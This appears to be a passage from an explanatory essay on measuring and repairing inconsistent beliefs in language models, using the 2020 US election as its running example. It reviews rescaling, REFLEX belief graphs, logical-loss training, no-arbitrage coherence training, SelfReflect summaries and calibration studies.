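A test of whether a model knows a fact can give a different result when only the order of the answer options changes. One test asked Mistral-7B whether its answers to academic questions were correct. When the options were shuffled, the test gave the same result on only 63% of the questions, although shuffling shouldn't change what the model knows. The overall scores stayed almost the same, so they didn't show that the model now appeared ignorant on different questions. Results weren't always more consistent for larger models.

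Zhao, Köksal and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and no written reasoning, and newer models may give different figures. Still, their results are a good reason not to conclude from one test with one wording that a model doesn't know a fact. The ranking measure that Gekhman and colleagues proposed, also in 2025, can count a model as knowing a fact even if it seldom states it.

### Verdicts

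The verdicts in this table are on whether a model knows that Biden won, assuming it can have beliefs. The invented cases are the same as before: a split of 0.55 and 0.40, double acceptance at 0.9 and 0.7, double rejection at 0.3 and 0.4, and a model that favours Biden under most wordings and Trump under some. The virtue definition is left out because there is no settled way to apply it.

| Conception of knowledge | Split | Double acceptance | Double rejection | Switching |
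|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | No. It isn't confident enough that Biden won. | No. It also believes that Trump won. | No. It doesn't believe that Biden won. | No. Under some wordings, it believes that Trump won. |
| Justified true belief | No. It is too unsure for outright belief. | Perhaps. A justified belief can exist alongside a contrary one. | No. It has no belief to justify. | Perhaps, under wordings where it has a good basis for "Biden". |
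| Safe true belief | No. At temperature 1, it names Trump in 40% of runs. | Only if it nearly always names Biden when asked who won. | No. It has no belief that could be safe. | No, if a trivial change of wording is enough to get "Trump". |
| Reliably produced true belief | No. The process names the winner only 55% of the time. | Not by its yes-or-no answers, half of which are wrong. | No. It has no belief, and one of its two rejections is wrong. | Only if nearly all ordinary wordings lead to "Biden". |
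| Ruling out relevant alternatives | No. Trump keeps a probability of 0.40. | No. It accepts the main alternative. | No. It hasn't ruled out that Biden lost. | Only under wordings where it rules Trump out. |
| Capacity to get it right | Perhaps, if it does much better on similar questions than its probabilities suggest. | Yes, if it dependably names Biden when asked who won. | Yes, if it dependably names Biden when asked who won, much as Jean gave the right date. | Yes, if it returns to "Biden" under neutral prompts. |

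## Whether making the answers consistent helps

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, and 0.7 when asked whether Donald Trump won it. Developers can remove the contradiction by rescaling the probabilities, correcting the answers with a separate program or retraining the model, but none of these methods guarantees that the model will then favor the true answer.

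### Rescaling and listing the options

The simplest method is to divide each probability by their total:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.5625

0.7 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.4375

The new numbers sum to one and improve the Brier score from 0.50 to 0.38. The score would have improved whoever had won, as with the earlier change to 0.6 and 0.4.

Rescaling hides the conflict because it discards the original total. A model that gave both men low probabilities, 0.09 and 0.07, would also end up with 0.5625 and 0.4375. Anyone who saw only the rescaled numbers would think either model was unsure which man had won. The method also assumes that one of the listed answers is right. If the list contained only Trump and Bernie Sanders, their rescaled probabilities would still sum to one.

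A developer can instead put both names in one question and have the model choose between them. The model then processes the names together, which it doesn't do under rescaling, and might give Biden a probability of 0.97. That may be all a user needs, but the model hasn't changed and can still answer "yes" to someone who asks only whether Trump won. Presenting an answer as the user's instead of the model's doesn't solve the problem either. In the tests of ownership bias, this lowered the model's confidence, but the totals stayed above 100%.

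Li and colleagues found this kind of hidden conflict in Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities. When they asked about one label at a time, Jev gave the statements an average probability of 0.380, although exactly one third of them were true. When Jev chose among all three labels, its probabilities summed to one by design, so checking only those probabilities would not have shown that the average was too high when it was asked about each label separately.

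### Correcting the answers afterwards

A program can also use the model's other answers to decide which of two incompatible claims to give up. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built such a system, called REFLEX. It works as follows:

1. Turn each possible answer into a statement, such as "Trump won the 2020 election".
2. Have the model write reasons that would imply each statement, then reasons for those reasons, up to a fixed depth.
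3. Add the negation of each statement.
4. Ask the model whether each statement is true and whether each set of reasons implies its conclusion, and record its confidence.
5. Add the rules that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false, and that exactly one answer is right.
6. Find the cheapest way to label every statement true or false. Overruling the model on a statement costs as much as its confidence, and breaking a rule costs as much as the weight of that rule.

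The statements and rules form a network that the researchers call a belief graph, with more than 350 nodes per question on average. A standard program called a MaxSAT solver carries out the last step.

In a small invented example, the model is more confident in the wrong answer. It accepts "Trump won" with a confidence of 0.80, "Biden won" with 0.70 and "Biden took office in January 2021" with 0.90. Accepting both winners carries a penalty of 1.00, and breaking the rule that Biden won if he took office carries a penalty of 0.85. At least one of the two must have won.

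| Statements to reject | Cost of overruling the model | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Trump won" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| "Biden won" | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| "Biden won" and "Biden took office" | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |

The remaining combinations have higher penalties or leave no winner, so the solver rejects "Trump won". Without the claim about taking office, it would have rejected "Biden won" instead, with a penalty of 0.70.

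The method therefore depends on the related claims being right. If the model had accepted "Trump took office in January 2021" with the same confidence of 0.90, and breaking the matching rule had carried the same penalty, the repair with the smallest penalty would again have been to reject "Biden won". The resulting claims would have been consistent but wrong about both who won and who took office.

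Kassner and colleagues tested the system on three sets of multiple-choice questions, using a model with 11 billion parameters that is now old. They measured consistency by taking the rules whose premises the system accepted and counting how often it also accepted the conclusion:

| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
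| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency had to rise, since the solver's task is to avoid breaking rules. Accuracy is the better test of whether the solver's changes replace false answers with true ones, and it hardly changed. The solver must have made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, or changed few answers.

The researchers also examined 50 questions that the system got wrong. In about 30% of these, it lacked a rule it needed, and in roughly another 30%, it failed to correct a false belief. In one case, the model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas could always provide fresh water. But it also accepted that deltas are a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver changed its answer to an incorrect one.

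The language model's weights don't change, so without the added program it will contradict itself as before. Kassner and colleagues suggested feeding the corrections back into the model but didn't try it.

A more recent method skips the graph and replaces the probabilities a model gives to "yes" with the nearest coherent ones. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) found that this raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made up of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. Accuracy can fall even though moving to the nearest coherent pair always improves the Brier score. If a true claim gets 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another, the method changes both to their average, 0.4. The Brier score improves from 0.80 to 0.72, but the model now rejects the claim in both wordings instead of one.

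### Training against broken rules

Training can change the model's own answers, so that it no longer needs a separate program to correct them. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, add a penalty for probability that a model places on combinations of answers that break a rule:

loss = −ln P(the rule holds)

They calculate this probability as if the claims were independent. For the rule that exactly one of two men won, with yes-probabilities b for Biden and t for Trump, it is b(1 − t) + (1 − b)t. Here is the loss for some invented pairs:

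| Biden | Trump | P(the rule holds) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 are coherent but still get a large penalty, because the formula treats the two claims as if they could both be true. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards certainty as well as consistency, and it is equally low whether the model is certain of the right man or the wrong one.

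Calanzone and colleagues saw a similar problem with rules of the form "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal". A model can satisfy this rule by treating "a daffodil is a flower" as false. They therefore added known facts to the rules, so that the model has to treat both "a daffodil is a flower" and "a daffodil is mortal" as true.

They trained a model with 770 million parameters on facts about seven entities and tested it on 85 others. In this table, consistency is the share of applicable rules that the model obeyed. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 for how well it picked out the true claims:

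| Training facts | Method | Consistency | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No further training | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mainly premises | Ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Mainly premises | Logical loss | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 5% of all facts | Ordinary training | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 5% of all facts | Logical loss | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 75% of all facts | Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 75% of all facts | Logical loss | 0.98 | 0.95 |

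The logical loss helped most when the model had few facts to learn from, because it could infer others from the rules. With 75% of the facts, ordinary training did just as well. A consistency score can also mean little. In the second row, about 90% of the training facts were false, so the model learned to call nearly everything false, yet its answers satisfied 72% of the rules that applied to them.

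In a later paper, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), the same researchers report that the method can combine several kinds of rule and extend to similar facts that the model wasn't trained on. The rules still have to come from outside the model, and someone has to write them correctly.

### Training against a bookmaker

Dragonevskiy proposes training a model against bets instead of a fixed list of rules. The proposal builds on the Dutch book argument, in which a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone with incoherent credences. By his definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader who bets on at most k related claims at a time can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. Yes-probabilities of 0.9 for Biden and 0.7 for Trump allow a profit of 0.30, so they meet the definition only if ε is at least 0.30. The definition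 limits the number of claims because checking a large set for full coherence can take an impractical amount of computation.

He treats different prompts for one claim as bets on the same thing. If a model gives "Biden won" a probability of 0.9 in one format and 0.1 in another, a trader can buy the bet at the low price and sell it at the high one. Ordinary training on text doesn't remove this inconsistency, because it never compares the probabilities of one claim in two contexts. A model can predict its training text perfectly and still give the same claim different probabilities in different contexts, as in the earlier election forum example.

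Before taking any measurements, Dragonevskiy planned to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 in all the models when the prompt format stayed the same. It was below 0.05 in all four models, but he continued because larger conflicts appeared between formats, in this case Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, 13.3% of claims allowed a profit above 0.25, which means the yes-probability differed by more than 0.5 between the formats.

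He then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible trader. In a first experiment, half of the four runs became coherent in a useless way. Some credences all settled at 0.5, and others became extreme and consistent with one another but lost their connection to the truth. He then added a Brier penalty for errors on claims whose truth was known, and got these averages from ten runs of each kind of training:

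| Version of the model | Profit on negations | Profit between formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Trained on facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Trained with both penalties | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

Learning facts raised accuracy by 28 percentage points without making the model more coherent. Adding the penalties made it much more coherent, but the further gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. The Brier penalty alone reduced the profit on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit between formats, so the improvement there came from the trader's penalty.

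The same training was less stable in the seven-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs got only 51% of the facts right. Four later runs with different settings did not have this problem. The tests used claims made from templates, and the paper has had no outside peer review, so the results need independent confirmation.

Dragonevskiy also found that the untrained seven-billion-parameter model was almost certain about nearly everything. Some of its apparent coherence came from this confidence, since a model that is certain a claim is true and certain its negation is false is consistent, even if it is wrong about both. He accepts that a coherent believer in a flat Earth would also pass his test. "Understanding" is therefore a generous name for what the test measures, although he uses the word only for how claims bear on one another.

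### Telling the user about the conflict

A model could report a conflict instead of removing it. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can summarise their own range of answers. Suppose a model names Biden in 55% of runs and Trump in 40% (invented figures). A faithful summary would be "Probably Biden, but possibly Trump", whereas answering only "Biden" would leave out the conflict.

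SelfReflect measures how well a summary captures the information in a model's answers. It samples 50 answers from the model, then another answer with one word removed. A second language model predicts the missing word twice, once from the 50 answers and once from the summary. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two predictions should match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. In a test with summaries of known quality, a complete summary scored better 94.2% of the time than one that left out some possibilities or details.

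Models did poorly when they had to write the summary without seeing any samples. Here are the scores, multiplied by 1,000, for two of the sixteen models in the main test:

| Model | One plain answer | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |

Reasoning about the possibilities gave worse summaries than answering the question directly. For the larger Qwen model, 36% of the summaries listed several answers when the samples contained only one, while 46% of plain answers gave a single answer when the samples contained several. Models trained specifically to reason did no better. Sampling answers and then summarising them worked, but it took nearly three times as long as a plain answer.

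These summaries also included the correct answer more often, in 76.0% of cases compared with 71.3% for plain answers. This helps if the user can check the alternatives. But the summaries were about twice as long, and a text that names more possibilities has more chances to include the right one.

SelfReflect measures only whether a summary matches the model's answers to one question. If a model always answers "Biden" when asked who won, the summary "Biden" would get a good score, even if the model also answered "yes" when asked whether Trump had won. Kirchhof and colleagues also say that they measure the model's uncertainty, not whether its answers are true.

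A reply such as "Sources conflict, but Biden won" makes a claim about the sources and commits to an answer, while reporting a split does neither. A model that gives Biden a probability of only 0.55 has no good basis for committing to that answer. The split also doesn't show that sources conflict, since it can also occur when the model never learned the fact. To report a conflict between sources, the model needs to have found them, for example by searching the web.

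When sources conflict, mentioning the conflict is most useful if the reader is likely to come across the other answer and the reply explains the difference. For example, "Mount Bartle Frere is 1,611 metres high, though many websites still give 1,622 from before the 2016 survey" is better than the height alone. If the user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election, just "Joe Biden" is usually better, because "sources conflict" could suggest that the result is in doubt. If the user asks why some people say Trump won, the reply should mention their claim and still be clear that Biden won. If the model never learned the fact, the reply should be "I don't know."

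### Coherent answers can be wrong or empty

A model that is certain Trump won the 2020 US presidential election is coherent but wrong. A model that gives one third each to Biden, Trump and anyone else is also coherent, but its probabilities don't indicate who won. Its Brier score of 0.67 is worse than the 0.50 of an incoherent model that gives them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.

Good calibration doesn't solve this problem. Matta and colleagues point out that if a model is right 40% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.4 makes it perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Calibration also depends on which questions are included, since a confidence of 0.4 is too high on the questions this model gets wrong.

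A model can also pass some tests of coherence by being certain of everything. Matta and colleagues compared two-part questions with their second parts. A similar pair would be "Who was vice-president to the winner of the 2020 US presidential election?" and "Who was Biden's vice-president?" The second should be easier because it supplies the winner, so confidence in the first shouldn't be higher. Stated confidence broke this rule in only 4.9% of cases, because nearly every number was close to one.

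Confidence, measured by how often sampled answers agreed, was higher for the harder question in 31% of cases. That figure probably overstates the incoherence, because higher confidence on the harder question is incoherent only when both questions get the same answer. If a model is confident that Trump won, it can be 90% confident in "Mike Pence" for the first question and 80% confident in "Kamala Harris" for the second without contradicting itself. With sixteen samples per question, chance will also have produced some of the violations.

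Matta and colleagues conclude that common ways to reduce calibration error leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. They compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained further on human feedback. In the further-trained version, calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but consistency between two-part questions and their parts got 15% worse. Its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance. This supports their warning that calibration can improve while answers get worse in other respects.

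Asking a smaller Llama model to reason step by step, by contrast, reduced the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and the inconsistency between questions and their parts from 0.244 to 0.144. The model remained almost as sensitive to wording, with the difference between paraphrases going from 0.498 to 0.488. Both comparisons used only 200 questions per task.

Incoherence can still reveal an error when nobody knows the right answer, as Jev's average of 0.380 did. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) is about using coherence to assess calibration without an answer key. But such a check can't show that a coherent model is right, or which of two conflicting answers a developer should keep.
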